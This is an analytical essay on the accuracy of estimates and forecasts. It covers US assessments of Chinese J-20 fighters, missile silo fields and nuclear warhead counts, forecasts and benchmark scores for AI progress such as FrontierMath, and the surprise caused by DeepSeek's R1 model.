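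China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and about 300 in service by mid-2025, according to RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*. Gates's forecast of zero was wrong and his forecast of a handful was badly wrong, but his forecast of a few hundred was right, and the forecast of 55 was almost exact. The general commanding American air forces in the Pacific later said he doubted that the forecast of a few hundred still held, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fifth Gen and the Future in the Asia Pacific*, but it did. Gates's statements, made within about a year of each other, can be quoted to show either that American officials underestimated the J-20 or that they did not.

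The later growth has been much faster. Andreas Rupprecht, who has followed Chinese aircraft for many years, told Newdick that China had probably taken delivery of about 500 J-20s by mid-2026. Such counts are uncertain. In late 2022 defence journalists used construction numbers on the aircraft to estimate that there were 200 or more, and a few months later a London institute counted at least 150 in front-line units.

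Chang and Dotson found "no universal trends" in American estimates. They usually found that government analysts knew about a weapon but expected it later than it came. Their fourth case was the missile China used to destroy one of its own weather satellites in January 2007. US officials had followed that programme closely and at most misjudged the timing of the test. But Chang and Dotson chose all four weapons because people were already calling them surprises. This excluded weapons that arrived on time or years behind schedule, so the study cannot show how often American analysts expected Chinese weapons later than they arrived.

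Their main explanation is that analysts were using an outdated picture of the Chinese arms industry. In the 1980s the industry had been bloated and slow to adapt. By the 2000s it had more money, foreign technology and help from civilian electronics firms, but analysts had not updated their expectations. Some of the evidence appeared in Chinese technical journals, which too few American analysts could read. Western experts had similarly underestimated Soviet industry in the 1940s, although in that case they had hardly seen the industry they were judging.

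Dorsett also worried about the opposite error. He saw China acquiring good individual weapons that it could not yet use together. Its navy had sent ships on a distant mission for the first time only in late 2008, and it had almost no ability to hunt submarines. He said it would be dangerous both to overestimate Chinese forces at the time and to underestimate how quickly they would learn. Analysts who had expected new weapons to arrive later than they did would have made the first mistake if they had responded by raising every estimate of Chinese strength.

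Congress had already tried to correct the estimates. A House committee complained in its comments on the intelligence budget for 2000 that the CIA's China analysts needed exposure to "contrary thinking". A commission under a retired general, John Tilelli, then reviewed their work. Its July 2001 report is secret, but the commission reportedly accused the CIA of unduly minimising the Chinese threat. Intelligence officials told the press that such reviews intimidated staff and risked politicising their judgments. Critics of Team B had often raised the same objection.

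### How researchers found the silos

China has kept some of its older intercontinental missiles in silos for decades, but its newer ones travelled on trucks, and most outside experts expected that to continue. In 2019 researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, a private group in Washington that publishes estimates of nuclear forces, noticed that China was building a few silos of a new kind at Jilantai, a missile training range. The Pentagon confirmed this in its 2020 report to Congress on China's military and judged that China was probably using the site to work out how to operate missiles from silos. The report also mentioned signs of new silos for the older DF-5 missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report* suggests that this referred to construction that two private researchers, Scott LaFoy and Decker Eveleth, had already described. By September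 2020, US officials had said publicly that China was experimenting with silos, but not that it was about to build hundreds.

At the end of June 2021, Eveleth and colleagues at the Middlebury Institute in California reported about 120 nearly identical construction sites in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. In July, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang. In August, a US Air Force research institute that works from public sources identified a third near Ordos, in Inner Mongolia. All three groups used commercial satellite photographs. Outside researchers now also use such photographs to monitor the construction of AI data centres.

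The sites' regular layout, a grid of holes about three kilometres apart, revealed what they were. The builders had covered many of the holes with large domes like those at Jilantai. The domes hid the work underneath but made the sites easy to recognise for anyone who had studied that training range. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the Federation's latest survey, that China's armed forces have standardised their bases so much that researchers can often identify a new one by its pattern and dimensions.

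The three fields can hold up to 320 launchers, according to *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026). In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had about 100 intercontinental missiles of all types, while the United States had 400 deployed. In about two years, China began building more silos than it had built intercontinental missiles in the previous forty, a faster change than the slow growth of a force that expands by 8 percent a year.

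### Whether American intelligence already knew

The public learned about the silos in 2021, but American intelligence has satellites with better cameras and may have known months earlier. After the report on Hami, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, wrote on Twitter that the public had now twice discovered what the command had been saying all along about a growing threat. The command would have written this if it already knew about the fields, but it might also have done so if it had known only that something large was under way and did not want to look uninformed.

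The Pentagon's next report, in November 2021, described all three silo fields. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that it officially covered events only up to December 2020. But construction at Hami apparently began only in early 2021, so the report must include later information. The official cutoff therefore does not show that the Pentagon knew about the fields at least six months before the public did.

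The Pentagon's forecasts are better evidence, though of a failure to predict the silos rather than to detect them. In its 2020 report, with data from late 2019, the Pentagon expected China's stockpile of nuclear warheads to at least double within ten years. A year later it expected the stockpile to grow about fivefold. Analysts who had foreseen 300 new silos are unlikely to have published the first forecast, unless they were keeping the evidence out of a public document. They may well have spotted the construction as soon as it began, even if they had not predicted it. Their predecessors had the same difficulty with Soviet silos in the 1960s.

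### The Pentagon's warhead figures

The 2020 report was the first in which the Pentagon gave a number for China's warheads. It has revised the estimate in most editions since, producing a series of estimates for the same target date.

| Report | Latest data | Warheads | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Late 2019 | Low 200s | At least double within ten years |
| 2021 | December 2020 | – | Up to 700 by 2027, at least 1,000 by 2030 |
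| 2022 | End of 2021 | Over 400 | About 1,500 by 2035, at the current pace |
| 2023 | 2023 | Over 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | Mid-2024 | Over 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | End of 2024 | Low 600s, with slower production | Over 1,000 by 2030 |

In its first forecast, the Pentagon thought China might take until the end of the decade to pass 400 warheads, but China did so within about two years (Bugos and Klare, 2023, *Pentagon*).

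Unlike the Soviet missile estimates, the Pentagon's forecast for 2030 then rose in a single jump, from a little over 400 to at least 1,000, and has stayed there. By the revision test used on the Soviet estimates, the Pentagon took in the news about the silos all at once.

However, a forecast that jumped once and was then repeated several times is a weak test. The phrase "over 1,000" could hide smaller changes in either direction. A forecast can also stay the same either because it is right or because nobody wants to reconsider it. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that warhead production had slowed, but it did not change the forecast.

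The arithmetic suggests this was reasonable. Kristensen (2024), in *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report*, calculates from the Pentagon's figures that China added about 400 warheads between 2019 and mid-2024, or roughly 90 a year. From about 620 at the end of 2024, China would need to add 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the beginning of 2030, or 63 a year to reach it by the end of 2030. Production could therefore fall 15 to 30 percent below its earlier average and China would still reach 1,000 on time.

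The slowdown is also hard to see in the published numbers. The 2024 report's data ran to the middle of 2024, and the 2025 report's data ran to the end of 2024. At the old pace, China would have added about 45 warheads in those six months, and a stockpile that grew from 605 to 650 would be "over 600" in one edition and more or less in the "low 600s" in the next. The Pentagon presumably has more precise figures than it publishes. The published figures are also old. *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* (Erickson, 2025) notes that the 2025 report came out on 23 December, later in the year than any earlier edition, so its newest warhead count was already about a year out of date.

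The forecast of 1,500 Chinese warheads in 2035 comes from extending an earlier one. In 2021 the Pentagon expected China to have 700 warheads in 2027 and 1,000 in 2030, and five more years of growth at 100 a year gives 1,500. The 2022 report said China would reach that number if it continued at the same pace, but many later speakers left out the condition. The Pentagon has not repeated the figure since 2022 and has not explained why. Korda says that the 2025 edition left out older assessments because they had not changed, but the 2023 and 2024 editions did not use that format and also omitted the figure. The Pentagon has not retracted the forecast, though the omission may mean that analysts lost confidence in a thirteen-year extrapolation.

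The supply of bomb material limits how many warheads a state can build, so it provides a separate check on these forecasts. Kristensen and colleagues cite an independent estimate from 2023 that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium in or available for weapons. They think this is enough for about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Adding more than 1,000 warheads by 2035 would require new production, and China had not made large amounts of plutonium for weapons since the early 1990s. China is building two reactors that could supply some. It describes them as civilian, but the Pentagon expects it to use them for weapons. Progress on the reactors is a useful indicator of how far the arsenal could grow in the 2030s, because reactors are much easier to observe than warheads.

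### A count that outsiders could not reproduce

The Federation of American Scientists makes its own estimate. Its researchers count missile launchers, submarines and bombers using satellite photographs and other public material, decide how many warheads each probably has, and add up the warheads. How this estimate compares with the Pentagon's has varied over time.

In 2020 the Federation estimated that China had 320 warheads, or 290 for late 2019, when the Pentagon's figure was in the low 200s. The Pentagon had written of "operational" warheads, which the Federation thought might exclude old aircraft bombs and warheads made for missiles and submarines not yet in service. Without those, the Federation's own figure fell to about 215.

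If that explanation is right, the Pentagon's first estimate counted fewer kinds of warhead than its later totals, which appear to include warheads for silos that China is still filling. Part of the increase from the low 200s to over 400 would then come from the broader count, although the silos show that most of the growth is real. The choice of baseline greatly affects how fast the growth appears. The stockpile nearly tripled in five years by the Pentagon's figures, but slightly more than doubled in a little over six by the Federation's, from 290 to about 620 in 2026.

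By 2026, Kristensen and colleagues could reach the Pentagon's warhead total from the forces they could observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Without those, their estimate would have been about 460. The Pentagon says that China has probably put missiles in more than 100 of the silos. Korda's team has not found enough evidence in commercial images of the silo fields to confirm this, though he acknowledges that the Pentagon may be relying on spies or intercepted messages.

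Estimates of China's future warhead count depend heavily on the silos because nobody outside China knows how it will fill them. China would need about 107 warheads to load a third of the 320 silos with single-warhead missiles, but 960 to load all of them with missiles that carry three each. The two cases would look much the same in satellite images. Some of the silos may not work, since the Pentagon's 2025 report mentions faulty lids, which it attributes to corruption in procurement.

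The Federation nevertheless published an estimate of about 620, very close to the Pentagon's. It reached that number by adopting the assumption about silos that the Pentagon's figure required, so the two estimates are not independent and the second adds less evidence than it seems to. Kristensen and colleagues openly acknowledge adopting the assumption, and they warn that analysts who build on one another's numbers can create an echo chamber.

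### Earlier forecasts that were too high

Before 2020, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, twice overestimated how large China's nuclear stockpile would become, although events since then, taken alone, would suggest that Americans underestimate China's nuclear forces. In 1984 the agency put the stockpile at 150 to 360 warheads and projected more than 800 by 1994. China still had fewer than 800 in 2026. In 1999 the agency projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon reported that year.

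The 1984 projection was the worse error, because it was wrong about the whole course of Chinese policy for at least thirty years. The 1999 projection was too high by a factor of two for its target date, but on the Pentagon's count China passed 460 warheads in about 2022 or 2023, so it was only two or three years early. It was also closer to what happened in the early 2020s than the 2020 forecast, which was made with twenty more years of evidence. Over those twenty years the arsenal had been small and had grown slowly, and a forecaster who gave that evidence proper weight would have expected slow growth to continue.

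This history contradicts a remark by General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that "China has outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, quotes the remark with approval in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* and thinks the Pentagon's count is still too low. He thinks it makes no sense for China to slow warhead production while expanding its missile force, and he suspects Chinese disinformation, bureaucratic bias or both.

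Schneider is right that the Pentagon should explain why the 2035 figure is missing. His main argument is weaker, because China could have made many of the warheads before the silos were ready for them, as Kristensen and colleagues assume. It could then keep loading missiles while producing fewer new warheads. The Federation estimated that 30 silos were loaded in early 2025, and the Pentagon put the figure at more than 100 that December. Schneider treats the difference as Chinese growth, but the two organisations have different evidence and different standards for calling a silo loaded, which may explain most of it. He offers no direct evidence of disinformation. He also cites a forecast of between 6,328 and 8,260 warheads by 2035, which would require China to add at least 600 a year.

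Senior officials have made claims almost as large. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that China might reach parity with the United States within four or five years. The Federation estimates the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads. To match it in five years, China would also have to add more than 600 warheads a year, about seven times its recent average. The claim is less extreme if it refers only to American warheads ready for use on missiles and at bomber bases. Kristensen has objected to that comparison because the Pentagon's figure for China covers its whole stockpile, most of which is probably in storage. Even if China had 1,500 warheads in 2035, it would have less than half as many as the United States has now.

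### The Chinese government's response

China has never published the size of its arsenal. When the Pentagon raised its estimate in November 2022, Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that China had "exercised utmost restraint" and kept its nuclear forces at the minimum national security required. Other officials have called the Pentagon's reports exaggerated and said they spread false narratives. But as Kristensen and colleagues observe, the government has not denied building the three silo fields, and has barely acknowledged them.

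In November 2025, China issued its first comprehensive policy paper on arms control since researchers found the silos. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, found that the policy paper neither admits a build-up nor explicitly explains one. In it, China repeats that it will not use nuclear weapons first and will never enter an arms race. China also blames the United States for strengthening US nuclear forces and missile defences, and says it is improving its own early warning, its speed of response and the survivability of its weapons.

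Those aims may explain the silos. A country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike may want many more of them, spread across many sites and ready to launch on warning. But the silos would also suit a country that wanted a much larger arsenal to coerce its neighbours. The Chinese government's statements do not help an analyst choose between these explanations, because it has never given a number for its "minimum level" and could apply the phrase to 1,500 warheads as easily as it did to 200.

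## Judging progress in AI: forecasts, benchmarks and moving standards

Progress in artificial intelligence has no fixed unit of measurement. Analysts disagree about how many warheads China has, but a warhead is the same unit in a 2026 count as in a 1984 one. Researchers measure AI progress mainly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that they give to successive models, and they write harder sets when models start getting nearly everything right. People have also changed their minds about which tasks require intelligence. Anyone judging how far AI has come in five years therefore has to check whether the benchmarks and the standard for what counts as intelligence have stayed the same.

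### The AI effect

In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called the AI effect an "odd paradox", because each success stops counting as intelligence and leaves researchers with only the unsolved problems. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made a similar point, usually quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Analysts should distinguish between two reactions that the term "AI effect" covers: dismissing a real gain, and learning from a machine's success that a test never measured what people thought it did.

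Speech recognition is an example of progress that people dismissed. Researchers once considered it a core problem of AI, but as the systems became reliable, people came to regard it as ordinary engineering. The task was to turn speech into text, and machines now do that, so their success was no reason to think the task had been badly chosen. Even if people no longer call the software AI, an intelligence service gains a great deal if it can transcribe every call it intercepts.

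Chess is different, because people had taken skill at it as a sign of general intelligence. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics objected that it relied on brute-force calculation and understood nothing. Its skill at chess was real, but it could not hold a conversation or recognise a face, so the critics were right that winning at chess did not require general intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement.

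An analyst can tell the two reactions apart by checking whether the systems that pass a test can also do the other things that passing was supposed to indicate. If they cannot, the analyst should conclude only that the systems can pass the test. A critic who raises the standard after every success without checking this is probably dismissing real gains.

Standards sometimes need to rise, though, because people also give machines too much credit. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. It used simple text processing, but many early users reportedly believed that it understood them.

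### What people call distinctively human

Santoro and Monin (2023) studied a related reaction in five experiments and surveys with 5,111 participants in all. They first sorted human attributes into those that people thought AI shared, such as using logic or language, and those that people thought were distinctively human, such as having a personality or beliefs. The inclusion of language in the first group is a sign of changing opinion, since researchers had earlier listed understanding language among the problems that only a general AI could solve.

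In the main experiment, as Stanford Graduate School of Business describes it, the researchers divided about 800 people into two groups. One read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes, such as morality and relationships, as more essential than the other group did.

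The direction of the effect is clearer than its practical importance. With about 400 people in each group, an experiment can usually detect a difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations, so a statistically reliable effect may be small. The participants rated what matters in a human being, not whether a machine's achievement was impressive. Someone may value morality more after reading about AI and still estimate AI's progress correctly. Santoro and Monin ask whether people will get used to AI advances and stop reacting this way.

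### Forecasts made in 2022

A forecast is harder to reinterpret afterwards if it includes a date and a number. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were relevant experts and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to each outcome.

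| What AI systems achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The actual score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

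Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes had been independent, the probability of all four occurring would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' estimates and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones. Albert Wohlstetter's 51 missile predictions are weaker as evidence for the same reason, since they were not independent either.

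The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Adjusting all forecasts toward faster change because of the AI results would have made the climate forecasts worse.

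Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change would have been useless for the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

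### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A later survey had a very different group of forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the answers of 421 people, most of whom found the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it. Many were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

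| Question | Value when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing problems in software | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
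| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two rows have a second starting figure because the organisers added results for o3, an OpenAI model, several weeks after the survey opened. The median forecast was nearly exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for OSWorld, Cybench and revenue, and too high for SWE-Bench Verified and public concern. So even people who expected very rapid progress erred in both directions. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could be due to chance.

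Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for causes in some respondents' explanations. Some had based their Cybench forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. Many thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores that suggested their models could be used for attacks.

The survey's revenue forecast started from an out-of-date baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline, so the old baseline explains roughly two-fifths of the forecast's shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a single year, which hardly anyone had expected.

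Fewer scored forecasts exist for 2026. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published new forecasts on 14 January. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that within weeks Cotra's software forecasts felt "much too conservative". In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra revisited ten other predictions five months before they were due, after AI systems had proved dozens of specialised theorems. Cotra had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Cotra at first thought this prediction was already wrong, but found the matter more ambiguous after examining it.

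Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress more than they do. A prediction that a score will stay below 60 percent fails on the day a model reaches 61, but nobody can say that a prediction of 90 percent was too high until the year ends. The 2026 forecasts cannot be judged fairly until then, when the overestimates can be counted too.

AI has also overtaken the largest recent panel's forecast on one question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. The panel's own report, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), dates the answers of its 277 experts to August and September 2025. They gave a 20 percent chance for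 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. About a year later, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, described OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra as solving Millennium problems. Events with a 20 percent chance happen one time in five, so this does not prove the experts wrong, but it adds to the evidence that they underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics.

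Some forecasters have revised their views several times and still been surprised. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher describes finding two new models well above expectations, raising those expectations, and then finding the next model above them again. Forecasters who revise their views too little in response to new evidence would be surprised repeatedly in the same direction. But people also tend to write about such surprises, since researchers whose expectations proved right have less reason to publish.

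Forecasting panels have moved the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040 compared with past technologies. After nine months, experts and superforecasters both gave more weight to the highest levels of importance. Experts gave about a 70 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, and superforecasters gave about 66 percent. In 2022 the superforecasters had been much more doubtful about AI than the experts. A single revision cannot show whether either group has moved far enough.

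### FrontierMath: from 5 to 97.6 percent

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 because the best models scored so high on older mathematics tests that the scores no longer separated them, a problem called benchmark saturation. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems in three tiers of difficulty, and the leading models solved fewer than 2 percent. Terence Tao, an eminent mathematician, thought the hardest tier might remain too difficult for AI for several years.

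AI models improved so quickly on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, that Epoch AI added a fourth tier of harder problems in 2025. To write them, professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a problem with an answer a computer could check. Epoch AI's website once suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

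| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Revised | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Revised | 97.6% |

The first and last scores come from henry, and the last was OpenAI's own. The others come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The revised tier has 41 unpublished problems, so a score of 97.6 percent means 40 solved. GPT-6 Astra also solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

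The revision accounts for part of the jump from 38 to 88 percent in the middle of the series. After OpenAI noticed more errors in the problems than it expected, Epoch AI used two AI models to look for suspect problems and had mathematicians check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42 percent of problems across all four tiers, whereas earlier human reviews had suggested about 5 percent. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If the flaws in those 19 problems had all caused the grader to reject right answers, a perfect model would have scored 62 percent on the original test.

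Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's account, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35 percent on the original Tier 4 and 72.5 percent on the revised one, and attributes most of the increase to the corrections. A rough calculation only partly supports this. GPT-5.5's first score corresponds to 17 right answers. Even if all 17 came from the roughly 30 sound problems, it solved fewer than 60 percent of those, and the same rate on the revised test would have given a score below 60 percent. The corrected problems may have been easier, or the two runs may have used different settings. Chance could also account for some of the gap, because the revised score has an error margin of about 7 points.

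The corrections also change how to interpret one successful forecast. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40 percent, and the published score was 40.7 percent. However, because of the errors in the test, that score understated what the models could do.

In November 2025, Epoch AI also let models use ten times as much text to reason and work on each problem, because they kept reaching the old limit. Some of the rise on the original version may therefore be due to the higher limit. Even so, scores rose from 5 to 38 percent before the revision and from 88 to 97.6 percent after it, so the models clearly improved a great deal.

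OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems on the original tier, with their solutions. The scores show no sign that this gave its models an advantage, though readers could reasonably suspect one. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 50 percent of those it could not. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 and 55 percent respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

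A model can reach the right answer by a method the test was not meant to measure. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one problem by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier AI attempts had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Comparing methods in this way can distinguish a real gain from a faulty test, which a percentage score alone cannot do.

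### Starting again near zero

Once a model has solved 40 out of 41 problems on a test, a much better model can gain only one more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, describes a harder test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, within $300 and 72 hours.

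GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent, and four other models solved none. These problems, the hardest mathematics test in September 2026, had no known answers, whereas the hardest test in July 2025 used problems whose answers were already known. A reader who saw only the scores, about 5 percent in 2025 and 3 percent in 2026, might have concluded that AI had made no progress.

Unlike the old test, the new one requires proofs to be written in Lean, which can take far more work than finding them. One earlier AI proof of an Erdős problem ran to 18 pages, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it had to include a proof of a result that the paper could cite. A low score may therefore partly reflect the work needed to write formal proofs. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the problems.

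The new baseline did not last long either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, a quarter of the list in about two months. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. This share is not comparable with the 3 percent, because these efforts did not follow the benchmark's limits on money and time.

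The same model can get very different scores on the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent for the model on ARC-AGI-3, another reasoning benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports 62.7 percent with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to its tasks and lets it keep notes. An analyst who added OpenAI's figure to the end of a series of ARC Prize's figures would report a leap caused largely by the change of method.

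Epoch AI tries to avoid restarting the scale by combining many benchmarks into one index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an index can continue when one of its tests saturates, but its scores don't easily show what a model can do. A single score also hides differences between skills. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on software engineering, despite its lower index score.

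No index can stop people's sense of what is remarkable from changing. Pantone, whose problem was the last in Tier 4 to be solved, told henry that he now found it hard to be surprised. Suppose a mathematician reads an AI-assisted proof that would have been one of the previous year's best results, and has almost forgotten it a few days later because several others have appeared. The proof no longer stands out, much as a steadily growing force stops looking unusual to an observer whose baseline keeps moving. This is not the AI effect in McCorduck's sense, because the mathematician might still think the proof important. The mathematician might not mention it when asked whether anything exceptional had happened that week, but would probably put it near the top if asked to compare the week's results with the previous year's.

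## DeepSeek, January 2025: a surprise with public warning signs

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat o1, OpenAI's model of the same kind, on several benchmarks, and anyone could download R1 for free. Langan Riekhof and Lin noted that R1 shocked policymakers in Washington because they had assumed that China could not compete. Public evidence against that assumption had been accumulating for about 20 months.

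### The public record before R1

| Date | What anyone could read |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The hedge fund High-Flyer founds DeepSeek. Its head, Liang Wenfeng, says the new company will pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people. |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek offers its V2 model at about 1 yuan per million tokens (short pieces of text), a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices. |
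| July 2024 | Liang tells an interviewer that "our destination is AGI" and that his problem is bans on advanced chips, not money. |
| August 2024 | A DeepSeek paper describes a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, built in 2021. |
| Late 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of R1. |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and publishes its training cost. |

CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, gives the founding date, and Liang's early statement of his aims appears in Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). The paper on the chips is *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* by An, Bi and colleagues (2024). ChinaTalk published the 2024 interview in English in *Deepseek*. Its introduction reported that the new R1 model had beaten o1 on several reasoning benchmarks and called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". That translation was public by 31 December, when ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly*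 (2024) discussed it. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also named R1, because the company had used an R1 model to teach V3 to reason.

Some outsiders had noticed DeepSeek much earlier. The chief analyst at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that Chinese models would become as much of a force as Chinese drones and electric cars.

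### Surprise on Wall Street and in Washington

On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17 percent. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* attributes the fall to fears that demand for Nvidia's chips would weaken. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* puts the loss in market value at $589 billion. In Congress, Representative John Moolenaar called for stronger export controls and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off AI cooperation with China, the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival* reported.

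OpenAI, too, was surprised that the first laboratory to catch up with it was Chinese, according to Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with national security officials. But its estimate of its lead was about right. At a conference covered by The Washington Times (2025), Mulligan said that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials that the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek "burst onto the scene" five months later.

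### What American intelligence had seen

Very little about this is public. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cites reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. It infers from officials' surprise that the intelligence agencies had done some initial research but had not warned of what DeepSeek's progress might mean.

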